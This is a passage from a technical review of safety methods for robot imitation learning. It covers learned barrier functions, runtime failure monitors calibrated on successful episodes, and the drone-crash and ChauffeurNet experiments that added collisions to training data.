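The method labels points "unsafe" when they lie just beyond the data. In the cup example, this layer would include some of the air above the laptop, but also some empty air on the other side of the route. Robey and colleagues acknowledge that if the experts drive around in a ring, the method labels points in the middle unsafe even when they are clearly safe. They therefore treat the middle as safe if the robot can only reach danger from there by crossing the ring. Detectors that treat the unfamiliar as dangerous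 have the same problem.

They prove that the certified set lies inside the territory if the data is dense enough and there is a known model of how the robot moves. The territory must lie inside a safe set that a person has defined, for instance by a minimum distance between two aircraft. The method therefore works out how to avoid a harm that somebody has already described, rather than discovering what counts as harm.

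In the aircraft test, Robey and colleagues used the distance rule to choose unsafe points, sampling states where the planes were within 1.1 times the minimum distance. They trained one barrier function on data from an automated controller and another on data from people steering planes in a web simulator. From every starting position tested, both kept the planes apart on courses that would otherwise have ended in collisions. A barrier function worked out by hand let the planes pass closer together, so the learned ones were probably more cautious than necessary.

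Dense enough data for a robot arm would be hard to collect. If the region to be covered is ten balls wide in each direction, covering it takes roughly 10ᵈ points in d dimensions. An arm with seven joints has seven positions and seven speeds, so d is 14 and the region needs roughly 10¹⁴ points, while NVIDIA's conversion of DROID has about 22 million frames. This comparison overstates the problem because real movements occupy only a small part of the space, but it also leaves out the position of every object in the room.

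Robey and colleagues recommend that experts demonstrate how to move away from the unsafe set. Such demonstrations would include recoveries, or at least approaches to danger followed by a retreat. DROID probably has few of these.

Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, extend the method to camera images and imperfect models of the robot, and test it in a driving simulator. The unsafe points still come from a layer around the data. The researchers assume that each sensor measurement corresponds to exactly one state and that the error in estimating that state has a known limit. A glass hidden behind a cereal box would violate the first assumption. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) combines constraint inference with barrier functions.

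### Applying the argument to DROID

The experiments described above used grids, simulators and people walking across a floor. DROID would be a much harder test, mainly because instructions such as "Put the cup in the sink" don't include the operators' costs, such as how they weighed speed against comfort or a clear view. Suppose the direct route was awkward to steer with the hand controllers, so its real cost was 7 instead of 4. Without a rule, the operator would then take the detour 73% of the time, and ten detours would give odds of only 23 to one in favour of a rule. A learner that still assumed a cost of 4 would calculate odds of 1.7 billion to one.

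Some operators were presumably also slower and clumsier than others. Chou and colleagues allow for demonstrations that cost up to a known factor more than the best safe path. If operators may spend up to twice the minimum, a detour that costs 6 proves only that paths costing less than 3 are unsafe. The direct route costs 4, so the detour proves nothing about the laptop. The proof works only if we know that operators spend less than 50% more than the minimum.

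Scobee and Sastry's method can infer only rules that every demonstration obeys, so one careless violation by an operator among 100 episodes is enough to exclude a rule. Filtering by success wouldn't remove that violation, so DROID's successful episodes are an unlabelled mixture of safe and possibly unsafe behaviour. Lindner and colleagues' method has the same weakness, because one unsafe demonstration expands the hull of behaviours it certifies as safe.

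A more tolerant model can still infer the rule when some demonstrations break it. If the model assumes that operators break the rule 1% of the time, then 99 detours and one crossing still favour the rule by about 10⁸⁹ to one at the original costs. Scobee and Sastry suggest relaxing their requirement when the data has no success or failure labels, and *One-Class Decision Trees* claims that its method is robust to a limited number of bad examples.

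A tolerant model can't distinguish a safety rule from a strong habit or show how bad a violation would be. Operators might avoid one route because it takes longer to line up the gripper and another because it passes over a hot stove, but both would appear as rarely used routes. One labelled episode in which the cup spilled would show the difference directly.

An action may be missing from the data for several reasons, and constraint inference handles them differently:

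| Why the action is missing | Example | Would the method forbid it? |
|---|---|---|
| It could cause harm, and operators avoided it | Carrying the cup over a laptop on the direct route | Yes, if the costs are right |
| Operators avoided it for another reason | Taking a route that is awkward to steer | Yes, wrongly |
| There are too few episodes | Taking an equally good route that three operators happened not to choose | Sometimes, wrongly |
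| The arm can't do it | Reaching beyond a joint's limit | Only if the model of the arm leaves out the limit |
| No task gave anyone a reason to do it | Carrying the cup over a laptop at the far end of the counter | No |

The last row probably covers some of the worst actions. Hitting a person hardly ever helps with a household task, so its absence from the demonstrations is almost no evidence of a rule against it. There would be better evidence if operators often steered around a person's hand that lay across the direct route, but DROID probably has few such episodes.

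This may not matter for a robot that plans the most efficient permitted path, because that path wouldn't swing the cup over the far end of the counter either. A cloned policy doesn't plan this way. Once compounding errors have taken it somewhere unfamiliar, it can make movements that no competent operator would be tempted to make. A filter that protects people from such a policy has to cover those movements too, and safe demonstrations give almost no evidence about them.

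## Detecting failure after training only on success

A robot can run a monitor instead of inferring rules in advance. The monitor is a separate program that compares each moment of a task with successful episodes and raises an alarm when they stop matching. It needs no rule against hitting people, because if a drifting policy swings the arm towards someone's hand, the scene should look unlike the training data, which can be enough to trigger the alarm. How well this protects people depends on how often unfamiliar scenes are also dangerous.

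### Reducing a scene to one score

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a two-part monitor called FAIL-Detect. One part gives each moment a score that should rise when something looks unfamiliar, and the other sets the threshold for an alarm. Neither part uses failed episodes.

They compared several scores. The most consistent, logpZO, uses flow matching, which trains a network to move data along a straight line towards random noise:

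1. An image encoder turns the camera views into a list of numbers. Adding the robot's state gives an observation O, which has 274 numbers in the simplest simulated tasks and 6,732 in the hardest real one.
2. Training pairs observations from successful demonstrations with random noise Z. The network f learns to predict the direction Z − O from any point on the line between them.
3. While the robot runs, the network makes a single prediction, Ẑ = O + f(O, 0). The score is the squared length of Ẑ.

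A familiar observation should fall near the centre of the noise distribution and get a low score. For an unfamiliar one, the network has to extrapolate, and its prediction usually falls further from the centre, though training doesn't guarantee this.

The logpZO score uses only observations, while random network distillation (RND) also uses the actions that the policy plans to take. RND trains a network on successful data to copy the output of another network, whose random weights stay fixed. The score is the squared difference between the two outputs, which should be larger for inputs unlike the training data. Neither score uses observations from before the last two, so neither can detect that the robot keeps trying the same grasp.

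### Setting the threshold

Xu and colleagues set the threshold with conformal prediction, a method that turns a set of past scores into a limit with a known false-alarm rate. They run the trained policy, keep the successful rollouts (episodes the policy produces on its own), and split these into two groups. They average the first group's scores at each moment t to get μₜ. For each rollout in the second group, they find the most that its score rises above μₜ. They choose a margin h at least as large as 95% of these peaks and set the threshold at each moment to μₜ + h. In simulation, they also widen the margin at moments when successful scores vary more.

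Suppose a robot has to carry a cup, and the second group has 19 successful rollouts whose peaks range from 0.3 to 2.5. With only 19 values, the 95% level requires using the largest one, so h is 2.5.

| Stage | Average score in successes | Threshold | Score in a new rollout | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching for the cup | 2 | 4.5 | 3 | No |
| Grasping it | 6 | 8.5 | 7.5 | No |
| Carrying it | 3 | 5.5 | 6 | Yes |

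A single threshold for the whole task would have to allow for the high scores that are normal during a grasp, so it would probably miss the 6.

The 95% guarantee holds because, if the new rollout is a success like the other 19, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the highest peak score, so the chance that the new one does is 1 in 20. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) sets its threshold this way, using the highest peak score from 19 successes per task. With N successes, where N is less than 19, the lowest false-alarm rate that can be guaranteed is 1 in N + 1. For one of their real tasks, Xu and colleagues set the margin from only 12 to 18 rollouts. With 12, a 5% setting can't guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1 in 13, or 7.7%.

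The guarantee itself is

P(scoreₜ ≤ thresholdₜ at every moment t) ≥ 1 − α

for a new successful rollout, where α is the chosen false-alarm rate, here 5%. It requires the new success and the calibration successes to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling their order would not change how likely the whole set is. In practice, that means the same policy, tasks and conditions. According to *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), worn hardware, drifting sensors and changing surroundings all break this assumption after deployment.

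The probability is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 19 successes, there is about a 14% chance (0.9¹⁹) of drawing a set that gives a true false-alarm rate above 10%.

The guarantee covers only successes, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. This helps explain an apparent disagreement between FAIL-Detect and *Forge failure v1*, a published set of 51 failed episodes from three assembly tasks. According to the dataset's description, a failure detector cannot be trained or calibrated without failures. FAIL-Detect shows that a detector can be trained and calibrated without them to limit false alarms, but measuring how many failures it misses still requires examples of failure.

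### Testing FAIL-Detect

Xu and colleagues tested the monitor on four simulated tasks, such as hanging a tool and passing a hammer between two arms. In the main tests, each task had 1,000 rollouts under normal conditions and 2,000 in which the camera moved up 10 centimetres partway through. They also tested it on a real station with two Franka arms, which had to fold a towel or clean up a spill, with 20 or 50 rollouts per setting.

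Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, so guessing gives 50%. FAIL-Detect averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robots. Those figures use whichever score worked best in each setting, so someone who had to pick one score in advance should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

The alarms usually came before an average successful rollout would have finished. The time-varying threshold accounts for much of this speed. STAC, an earlier method, raises an alarm when consecutive plans disagree, and it uses one fixed threshold. In a task that involved putting a square nut on a peg, STAC took 352 steps on average to raise an alarm with its fixed threshold and 119 with the time-varying one. A successful rollout took 151 steps. However, in a task that involved moving a can, the time-varying threshold made STAC less accurate.

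An alarm can come before a typical successful run would have ended and still be too late to prevent damage. In Xu and colleagues' examples, the alarm came as the nut slipped out of the gripper and as both arms dropped the hammer. An alarm at that point can save time, but it would not keep a glass from breaking.

### Adding failed rollouts

Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) trained their monitor, *SAFE*, on both successes and failures. A small network computes a failure score from a VLA's internal features, which are the numbers in its last layer just before it produces an action. Training raises the score at every step of a failed rollout and lowers it at every step of a successful one, so each rollout needs only one label. SAFE sets its threshold by conformal prediction on successes, as FAIL-Detect does.

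The idea depends on failures in different tasks producing similar features inside the VLA. In one simulated benchmark, features from failing rollouts of different tasks did gather in the same region. Gu and colleagues therefore held some tasks out of training to test whether the monitor would also work on them.

| | FAIL-Detect | SAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Training data for the score | Successful demonstrations | Successful and failed rollouts |
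| Real robot | Two Franka arms | One Franka arm |
| Real tasks | Folding a towel, cleaning up a spill | 13 short tasks, such as closing a drawer |
| Real rollouts | 20 or 50 per test setting | 30 successes and 30 failures per task |
| Simulated tests | 4 tasks, with 1,000 to 2,000 rollouts per main setting | 10 tasks with 50 rollouts for each of three VLAs, and 8 tasks with 100 rollouts for a fourth |
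| Accuracy on real robots | About 74% balanced accuracy | ROC-AUC of 87 on trained tasks and 64 on new ones |
| Detection time | Usually before an average success would end | In simulation, often before the moment a person marked as the failure |

ROC-AUC is the probability, as a percentage, that the monitor scores a random failed rollout higher than a random successful one, so 50 is no better than chance. It isn't comparable with balanced accuracy. SAFE's 87 is slightly optimistic because the researchers chose the monitor's settings using the same rollouts that produced this score.

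The drop to 64 matters most because a household robot will often get new tasks. The policy in this test was a VLA trained on DROID, and its features didn't visibly separate into successes and failures. Gu and colleagues suggest that the real tasks were more varied, so their failures had less in common.

In simulation with one VLA, SAFE flagged 40% of the failures after the first step. Nothing had gone wrong by then, so the monitor was presumably detecting how hard the starting scene was for that policy. Such an early warning is useful because the robot could skip the task before touching anything.

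Differences in rollout length can also make a monitor look better than it is. In the simulator, rollouts stopped when the robot succeeded and otherwise ran until time was up. A monitor that only counted steps would have separated successes from failures perfectly, so Gu and colleagues compared scores at the same step within each task.

### What the failures add

SAFE beat logpZO on new tasks in simulation, 78 to 71, but both methods used failure data. Gu and colleagues adapted logpZO by training one model on successes and another on failures and taking the difference. They also replaced the original observations with the VLA's features. The result shows that SAFE made better use of the failures than the adapted score did, but it doesn't show how much a monitor gains from failure data.

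A fairer comparison is with a simplified version of STAC, which needs no training on either outcome. On the three simulated benchmarks where both ran, the better SAFE variant averaged about 80 on new tasks and the simplified STAC about 74. On the real robot, SAFE scored 64 and the simplified STAC scored 38, which is worse than chance. Failure data seems to help, though the two monitors also use different signals.

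*FailureSpot* (2026) varied how many rollouts had a success or failure label and how many also had the time at which the failure began. Adding either kind of label improved detection, but the timed labels helped much more. DROID has only success or failure labels, which are easier to collect.

Monitors trained on good failure data can work very well. In one simulated test, *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports a monitor that caught 99% of failures with 3% false alarms, typically 10 steps after the failure began. Monitors for a physical robot, which had at most 14 failures per task to learn from, did much worse. The small number of failures wasn't the main reason, because monitors trained on simulated data cut to the same size still scored between 0.86 and 1.00 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, while the physical robot's monitors scored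 0.70 and 0.60.

The difference was how much of each failure the recordings contained. Operators stopped the real robot soon after something went wrong, leaving only about two seconds of footage after that point. Stopping the robot this quickly may also limit what a monitor can learn from DROID's failures.

### Alarms at harmless novelty

A monitor trained only on successes treats unfamiliar situations as failures, so it will sometimes stop a robot that is succeeding. Xu and colleagues measured this on real robots by replacing the white and grey towels from the training data with a green one, or by starting with a crumpled towel next to a spatula. The policies still succeeded in 52% to 76% of these rollouts. But with thresholds set under normal conditions, most scores flagged too many rollouts as failures, in some cases including almost every successful one.

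Xu and colleagues note that many of these successes were slow and jerky, and suggest that perhaps they should count as failures. That's a reasonable point about quality, and a jerky arm can be a hazard, but the detector would raise the same alarm if the arm moved smoothly and only the towel had changed colour. Setting new thresholds from successes in the new conditions helped, but someone has to collect those successes in every kitchen.

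SAFE has a milder version of the problem because its thresholds come from the tasks it trained on. On three of its five benchmarks, its false alarm rate on new tasks was higher than the chosen rate.

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) tried to detect when the policy is uncertain instead of when the scene is new. They fine-tuned two copies of the policy on the same data in different orders, then measured how much the copies' actions differed. If both copies predict similar actions for a green towel, there is no alarm, even if the color is new. They set the alarm threshold using 20 successful rollouts per task, or 10 on the real robot.

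The new method raised false alarms on 19% of successes, compared with 42% for logpZO and 46% for RND. Its balanced accuracy was 72%, compared with 64% for logpZO. If these averages cover the same rollouts, the new method caught about 63% of failures and logpZO about 70%. So the improvement came from fewer false alarms, and the new method probably missed a few more failures than logpZO.

Other monitors filter alarms by relevance to the task. *RAFAIL* (2026) scores the relationships that matter at each stage of a task, such as the one between the gripper and the cup, and suppresses deviations in the rest. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) passes each anomaly to a vision-language model, which discards those that don't threaten the task. Related models, such as the one in *Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025), explain failures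 in words. A child's hand at the edge of the table may not threaten the task, so these filters could discard the most important alarm.

### Silence when the scene looks familiar

A detector trained only on successes can also miss a failure when the scene resembles its training data. *EqC* (2026) notes that robots often fail in ordinary set-ups because an object slips, a camera's view is blocked or small control errors build up. Xu and colleagues tested STAC and a clustering method on the square-nut task under normal conditions, and both classified most rollouts as successes, including many of the failures. Both methods did better under changed conditions, probably because the failures then looked less like the training data.

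Even the learned scores sometimes relied more on simple signals, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the camera images. Such a monitor could miss a misplaced cup, because the gripper is open after both good and bad placements.

Some recordings don't contain the evidence needed to detect a failure. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) simulated episodes that the robot's own check wrongly counted as successes. Joint readings were enough to find almost all the failed object transfers, but only some of the failed insertions, which needed camera images as well. In the Forge assembly tasks, the gap between parts is about a tenth of a millimetre, and low-resolution images can't show whether a part is touching or jammed, but a force sensor shows this clearly.

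A policy can also fail with complete confidence. In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) combine two signals that don't need failure data. One measures how far the VLA's internal features are from those in its training data, and the other measures whether each new plan agrees with the previous one. In tests on six real tasks with two VLAs and about 80 rollouts per policy and task, the method was among the three best on nearly all tasks and added only 1 to 3 milliseconds to each decision. But it can miss a robot that smoothly stops or ignores its instruction, because both signals then look normal. They warn that it shouldn't be the only safeguard for robots around people.

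The way a monitor combines its signals affects whether it raises more false alarms or misses more failures. VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either of its two signals is too high, so if each has a 5% false-alarm rate, the combined rate can reach 10%. An earlier method, in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), raises an alarm only when the scene is unfamiliar and the robot's actions are uncertain. With the same rate for each signal, this keeps false alarms at or below 5%, but the method misses any failure that only one signal detects.

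These monitors have a more basic problem with detecting harm. They all define success by the task, so the calibration rollouts can include unsafe successes. The method then sets a threshold that triggers no alarm on about 95% of the calibration rollouts, safe or not. SAFE's training would also lower the scores of unsafe successes.

Researchers could check the calibration rollouts for unsafe events and keep only the safe ones. This is practical with 20 rollouts and probably with 1,000, but the data used to train the score is much harder to clean.

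### After the alarm

Gu and colleagues suggest that after a failure alarm, the robot could stop, backtrack or ask for help. None of these options requires a policy trained on examples of recovery, though each has limits.

Stopping is the simplest response to a detected failure, since a few lines of code outside the policy can do it. It also restores a behaviour that the idle filter removes from DROID. But stopping isn't always safe. A robot that freezes with a tilted cup over a laptop keeps pouring, and an arm that freezes against someone's hand may keep pressing. Someone has to decide in advance when the robot should hold still, let go or lower the object, which is close to writing the safety rules the monitor was supposed to make unnecessary.

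The robot could backtrack by reversing its recent movements until the score falls below the threshold. The arm has just travelled that path, so it probably won't hit anything fixed. But reversing the arm doesn't put objects back where they were or undo a spill. If the robot then hands control back to the same policy in nearly the same situation, it may well make the same mistake.

A person can handle more of these cases, and Seligmann and colleagues propose human takeover as a next step. Recording the takeover would also produce an example of recovery that could be added to the training data, as in DAgger.

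The difficulty is that the robot would call for help too often. At roughly the pace of DROID's operators, a robot working for eight hours would complete about 1,700 episodes. With a 5% false-alarm rate, it would call for help unnecessarily about 85 times a day, or roughly once every six minutes. If one episode in 1,000 would hurt someone or break something, fewer than two calls a day would concern such an episode. At the 19% rate that Römer and colleagues measured, the robot would raise more than 300 false alarms a day, and the person answering them would probably stop looking closely.

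## Two early experiments that added crashes on purpose

Monitors trained only on successes get few, if any, examples of danger. Before the large robot datasets existed, two teams deliberately supplied such examples. Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017), in *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, flew a small drone into objects 11,500 times. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, altered recordings of good human driving so that some contained collisions that never happened. Neither team used a robot arm, but the experiments give an early measure of the benefits and drawbacks of including bad outcomes in training data.

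### Crashing a drone 11,500 times

Drone pilots avoid obstacles when they can, just as DROID's operators steer around the glass on the counter, so recordings of drone flights contain almost no bad examples. Gandhi and colleagues wanted a dataset with many bad examples. They used a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a hobby drone with a camera, an accelerometer and a hull that protects its rotors.

The drone collected the data by itself. It took off, flew straight in a random direction until it hit something, returned to its starting point and picked another direction. In about 40 hours of flying across 20 indoor environments, it crashed every 12 or 13 seconds on average. The team chose not to have a person crash the drone on purpose, because human intuition would have biased the choice of what to hit. After training a first policy, they flew the drone with it and recorded the crashes it still caused. DAgger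 also collects data from situations a policy leads to, but this method didn't need an expert to supply the right action.

Gandhi and colleagues used the accelerometer to find the exact moment of each impact. They labelled the images from the start of each flight as safe and the last ones before the impact as about to collide, and ignored those in between. Every flight therefore produced examples of both kinds without anyone having to watch the footage.

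The team then trained AlexNet, an image-recognition network, to predict from an image whether it was safe to fly straight ahead. The drone had no demonstrations of turning, so to steer, it ran the network on the whole camera image and on crops of the left and right sides. For example, if the network gives 0.9 for straight ahead, 0.3 for the left and 0.8 for the right, and 0.9 is above a chosen threshold, the drone flies forward while turning right at a rate proportional to 0.8 − 0.3. If the score for straight ahead is below the threshold, the drone stops and turns towards the higher-scoring side until the straight-ahead score rises.

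Gandhi and colleagues tested the drone in six places, with five runs in each, against three alternatives:

- a straight line in the best available direction, which the researchers chose
- a policy that steered using distances estimated from the camera image by a network trained on about 220,000 indoor examples
- people with a joystick, who saw only the drone's camera view

| Average metres before a collision | Straight line | Estimated distances | Trained on crashes | Human pilot |
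|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor with a glass door | 3.3 | 3.1 | 27.9 | 84.0 |
| Office floor (in the training data) | 6.2 | 14.0 | 54.0 | 99.9 |
| Building entrance (in the training data) | 2.7 | 13.4 | 42.3 | 119.6 |
| Hallway | 6.2 | 24.9 | 115.2 | 95.7 |
| Hallway with chairs | 2.7 | 25.5 | 86.9 | 69.3 |
| Wean Hall, with right-angled turns | 4.2 | 11.6 | 22.4 | 70.6 |

The drone trained on crashes flew about two to nine times as far as the one that estimated distances. It beat the human pilots in both hallways, but in the other four places the pilots flew roughly two to three times as far.

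The largest gain was at the glass door. Glass made the distance network overestimate the distance to the nearest obstacle. The drone trained on crashes had already flown into glass, and Gandhi and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to recognize visual features of glass. This is a good argument for real crashes, because nobody had to know in advance that glass was a hazard.

However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the crashes. None of the alternatives was the same system trained without the crash data, and the policy that estimated distances also used different data and steered differently. A cleaner test would have trained an unfamiliarity score, like the ones in FAIL-Detect, on only the safe images and used it to steer the same drone.

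The trained drone also kept crashing. Its average flight lasted between 47 seconds and three and a half minutes, depending on the place. *Collision Replay* (2021) later rebuilt the classifier's training task and varied how many steps before an impact were labeled as near. The F1 score, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.85 with two steps to 0.62 with eight. Earlier warnings were less reliable, which would matter for an arm that needs time to stop.

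### Editing good driving into collisions

A car can't collect data this way. The self-driving company Waymo didn't want expert drivers to get into near-collisions or climb kerbs just to show a network how to recover, according to *Learning to Drive* (2018), its blog post about ChauffeurNet.

The training data was about 26 million examples of real driving, equivalent to 60 days of nonstop driving, and contained no collisions. The network takes in a simplified overhead map showing the road, the traffic lights, the intended route, and other vehicles and people as boxes. It outputs a path of ten points covering the next two seconds. When the network was trained only to imitate the recorded driving, the car sometimes got stuck behind a parked vehicle or drove into it, even where there was room to pass.

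Bansal and colleagues therefore made altered copies of some recordings:

1. They kept the start and end of a recorded path, moved its midpoint by up to half a metre along each axis, and turned the car's heading there by up to 60 degrees.
2. They fitted a smooth path through the start, the new midpoint and the end, and discarded paths that curved too sharply to be practical.
3. They kept paths that hit another road user or left the road.
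4. They gave each altered example a tenth of the weight of a real one, so that the network wouldn't learn to swerve.

The second half of an altered path is a recovery, because the car starts off-centre and pointing the wrong way and ends back on its original course. Human drivers rarely provide examples of recoveries.

The editing is practical only because the input is a drawn map, which software can redraw from the car's new position. A similar edit to a DROID episode would require generating three camera views of the arm in a place it never reached.

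The altered paths that hit something serve a different purpose. To keep the network from simply copying them, Bansal and colleagues added a penalty for collisions:

L = (1/WH) Σₓ Σᵧ Bₖ(x, y) · Objₖ(x, y)

W and H are the width and height of the map in pixels. Bₖ(x, y) is the network's predicted probability that the car will cover pixel (x, y) at future step k, and Objₖ(x, y) is 1 if another road user covers that pixel at that step and 0 otherwise. If the network gives 0.9 to ten pixels that a parked car occupies, the sum is 9. If it moves the path clear of the parked car, the sum is 0. A second penalty works the same way for pixels that are off the road.

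Unlike plain cloning, this penalty separates a harmful departure from the data from a harmless detour, because the detour overlaps with nothing.

Without the altered paths, the network would soon stop learning from the penalty. The human drivers never hit anything in the recordings, so the overlap is zero once the network's predictions are close to what the drivers did. The altered paths keep producing overlaps throughout training.

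When an altered path hits a parked car, the imitation part of the training rewards the network for copying the path, while the collision penalty discourages this. Bansal and colleagues tried two remedies. One halved the weight of imitation for all examples. The other, imitation dropout, turned imitation off for a random half of the examples, leaving only the penalties and a few related objectives.

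### Which ingredients prevented collisions

Bansal and colleagues trained five models, adding the ingredients in order, and tested them in a simulator. All five handled simple situations such as stop signs and red lights well. They differed in three harder scenarios, each with 20 variations. The table gives *ChauffeurNet*'s results as percentages of the 20 runs in each scenario.

| Training | Parked car: passes / collides / gets stuck | Knocked off course on a bend: recovers / gets stuck | Slow car ahead: slows / collides / gets stuck |
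|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 20 / 50 / 30 | 0 / 100 | 75 / 0 / 25 |
| Adding altered paths | 55 / 45 / 0 | 50 / 50 | 95 / 5 / 0 |
| Adding penalties as well | 40 / 60 / 0 | 50 / 50 | 95 / 5 / 0 |
| Penalties, with imitation at half weight | 55 / 45 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| Penalties, with imitation dropout | 90 / 10 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 85 / 5 / 10 |

With the parked car, the altered paths alone nearly tripled the share of runs in which the car got past it. Almost all of the gain came from runs where the car had previously got stuck rather than crashed, and collisions fell by just one run in 20.

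Penalising crashes didn't help at first either. The number of runs with collisions rose from 9 to 12, a difference small enough to be chance. It fell to 2 only with imitation dropout, so showing the network crashes and penalising them did little while training also rewarded it for copying them. In some variations the car approached too fast to steer around the obstacle, so even a perfect driver might not have avoided every collision.

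The results differed on the bend, where the car started off-centre with the wrong heading. The model trained by imitation alone never recovered. Adding altered paths to the training let the car recover only from the slower half of the starts. Both models trained with less imitation recovered every time, presumably because the penalties had relatively more influence.

Behind the slow car, the model trained only by imitation never collided, but it got stuck in 5 of 20 runs. The model trained with imitation at half weight did best here. The model with imitation dropout, by far the safest around parked cars, collided once and grazed the left edge of the road twice while trying to get past. Training on crashes made it more willing to steer around obstacles, sometimes unsafely.

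We can't tell from the table how much of the improvement came from the crashes and how much from the recoveries, because no model had the penalties without the altered paths, and none had altered paths with the collisions removed.

Bansal and colleagues also measured how closely the models predicted the paths of human drivers on 10,000 recorded examples. The imitation-only model was more accurate than the one with imitation dropout, so a developer choosing on that measure would have picked the model that hit the parked car five times as often. Re-Mix relies on a similar measure.

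The collision figures come only from the simulator. Waymo also tested the final model in a minivan on a private track, where it followed a curved lane and handled stop signs and turns. Bansal and colleagues acknowledged that the model wasn't yet fully competitive with conventional motion planning.

### Real impacts or an exact definition of harm

The crashes damaged the drone but produced data from real collisions, including impacts with glass that a distance sensor or a map might have missed. The accelerometer only detects that the drone has hit something, so the labels don't distinguish a serious impact from a trivial one.

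ChauffeurNet's crashes damaged no hardware, and the formula gives an exact penalty and a direction in which to improve. However, the method can penalise only collisions with objects on the map. If the perception system misses a cyclist, driving through the cyclist adds no penalty. The penalty as written also grows with the area of overlap. Seen from above, a person covers perhaps a twenty-fifth of the area of a car, so the penalty for running someone over would be much smaller than for hitting a parked car. An engineer who noticed this could fix it by giving people a larger weight.

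*Model-Based Imitation Learning For Monocular Vision-Based Navigation* (2026) points out that computed labels for clearance, the gap between the robot and the nearest obstacle, are also easier to get than recorded collisions and can cover paths that the robot never took.

Gandhi and colleagues could afford to crash the drone because its hull was cheap and easy to replace, and they considered even the cost of a catastrophic failure negligible. After a crash, the drone could usually fly back on its own and try again, whereas if a robot arm knocks a glass off a counter, a person has to sweep up and replace the glass.

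Weight matters too, because kinetic energy is proportional to mass. If the moving part of an arm weighs 5 kilograms and the drone half a kilogram, the arm hits with ten times the energy at the same speed. An arm can also trap a hand against a table and keep pressing. Nobody could ethically record 11,500 collisions between an arm and people's hands, and researchers are still working out how much contact is harmful. According to Kirschner, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database*, existing safety thresholds often rely on blunt-impact data from an international standard, which doesn't cover edged or pointed objects. They used pig tissue as a stand-in to establish thresholds for hands and fingers.

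ChauffeurNet's definition of harm doesn't carry over to robot arms either. A car should never overlap with another road user, but an arm has to touch things to do its job. *Prism-GRPO* (2026) uses a written rule to judge whether a robot lifting a pot has collided with anything. Touching the pot never counts as a collision, however firm the grip, but any touch that moves another object does. The rule is simple to apply, but it misses a grip that crushes the pot and counts a harmless nudge to a sponge as a collision.

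Whether a collision is safe also depends on context. *New AI Lets Robots Decide Which Collisions Are Safe* (Bovitz, 2026) describes a University of Southern California system that treats a plastic bottle as harmless to touch on its own but unsafe to touch when it stands next to a glass one. *OOPSIEVERSE* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing simulators have no general way to detect or measure damage, and presents a simulator that can.

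### Robot arms since 2025

Much of the recent work on robot arms includes recoveries, as ChauffeurNet did, but leaves out the crashes. DART, which dates from 2017, about the same time as the drone experiment, perturbs the teacher's actions so that the recordings include corrections. *DiscoDemo* (2026) still uses it as a baseline. In *Adversarial Data Collection* (2025), people disturb the scene during the demonstration. *RESample* (2025) adds recoveries from failures that the policy itself caused, on the grounds that current large datasets rarely include them.

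Simulation makes this cheaper. *ARSTAG* (2026) pushes a simulated arm off course or makes a grasp fail, and a scripted expert continues from there. The training set includes only the successful continuations, not the disturbances. *ELMO* (2026) gives its scripted expert a wrong estimate of where to pick, place or push, so that it has to correct itself. The team generated 10,000 clean tasks and 2,500 with corrections. Removing collisions and invalid layouts left 8,441 and 2,097.

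Discarding the bad part avoids ChauffeurNet's conflict between imitation and penalty, but it also loses the information that a collision is worse than any other departure from the data. *ESCAPE* (2026) recovers some of that information by collecting much of its training data close to collisions, though the data still contains no crashes. It runs a policy in simulation, finds states where a collision is likely, moves the arm back to an earlier position and has a motion planner generate a corrective demonstration from there.

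Recovery data seems to help only when there is a lot of it. *RePO-VLA* (2026) used 200 expert demonstrations and 50 teleoperated recoveries per task on real arms. With these amounts, the full method, which also learns from the failed stretches, did not consistently outperform the model from its first training phase. With four times as many recoveries on two of the tasks, its average success rate was 45 percentage points higher than π0.5's in normal conditions and 55 points higher when the researchers disturbed the robot.

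The size of the disturbance has to suit the task. Half a metre is reasonable for a car, but one task in *Self-Augmented Robot Trajectory* (2025) is to put a 3-centimetre peg in a 5-centimetre hole, which leaves 1 centimetre on each side. The demonstrator annotates the precision required, and the method generates variations within that limit. Other teams perturb good episodes for a different purpose, to create labelled failures for training failure detectors.

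A few groups collect real collisions in low-risk settings. In *CLASH* (2026), a Franka arm holds one block and strikes another with it. A collision model fine-tuned on a small number of these impacts predicted the results more accurately than MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator whose accuracy was limited by effects it doesn't model. So real impacts still provide information that simulation lacks, though a block is very different from a hand. *DevGRU* (2026) combines the two older approaches on a mobile robot rather than an arm. An operator recorded every collision that the first policy caused, and the researchers then computed a collision-free path for each one to use in training.

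Collisions with people have to be staged. For *LiHRA* (2025), a dataset for training risk monitors, an actor worked next to a robot and pretended to be hit by accident. The actor also performed the same actions safely, so a monitor can be trained on both normal handovers and ones that end in a collision. But an actor who knows what is coming may not move like someone taken by surprise.

In *VLA-Stem* (2026), a safety policy trained only in simulation ran alongside a VLA on a real UR7e arm, with 15 trials per task and scenario. With obstacles in the way, the policy cut the collision rate from 73–100% to 20–40% and raised task success from at most 20% to 47–60%. The system relied on printed markers to locate the obstacles, much as ChauffeurNet relied on its map.

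## Adding 20,000 failed episodes to 38,000 demonstrations

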